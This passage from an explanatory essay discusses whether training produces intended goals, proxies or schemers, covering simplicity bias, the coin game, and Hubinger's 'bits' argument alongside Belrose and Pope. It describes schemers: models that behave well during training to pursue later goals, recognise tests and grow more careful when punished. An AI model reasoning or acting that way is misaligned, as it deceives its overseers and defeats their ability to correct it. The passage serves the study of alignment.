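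The bias is reassuring more generally only if the intended goal is simple for the network learning it. This is more plausible for a pretrained language model, which may already have a concept of what a user wants, than for a network that starts from random weights. Harmful goals must also need so many more fixed bits than the intended goal that their number does not make up for their complexity. Training must also favour functions that many weight settings compute, since otherwise it would not matter how many settings compute the intended goal.

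### When it would be a reason for concern

Worrying about ordinary proxies requires weaker assumptions than worrying about scheming. A proxy is a concern if it fits the training data almost as well as the intended goal, is easier for training to find, and leads to different behaviour in situations that matter. All three conditions held in the coin game. Designers of larger systems may not know in which situations the proxy and the intended goal would lead to different behaviour, so they may not include those situations in training.

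A better goal might also never appear. If a proxy earns full reward in training, the reward doesn't push the network towards the intended goal, much as a population can settle on a common form before a fitter one arises. This lasts only if later training doesn't penalise the proxy either. Adding a few levels with moved coins worked because the agent's mistakes were visible and reduced its reward.

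Schemers, models that behave well for the sake of some later goal, would not make such visible mistakes. Hubinger argues that once a model is scheming, its final goal no longer affects its reward, so training does little to change that goal. Punishing a caught schemer might only make it more careful. This reasoning holds only if the model is good enough at recognising tests and if training can more easily improve the deception than remove it.

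How much designers would have to change training depends on how much less likely it is to produce honest models than schemers. Hubinger expresses this disadvantage in bits, where each bit halves the probability of honest models relative to schemers. At ten bits, honest models would be about a thousand times less likely, and fairly modest changes to training might be enough. At 10,000 bits, designers would probably have to change how training works altogether. Hubinger does not know how large the disadvantage is, and Belrose and Pope's arguments imply that it may not exist.
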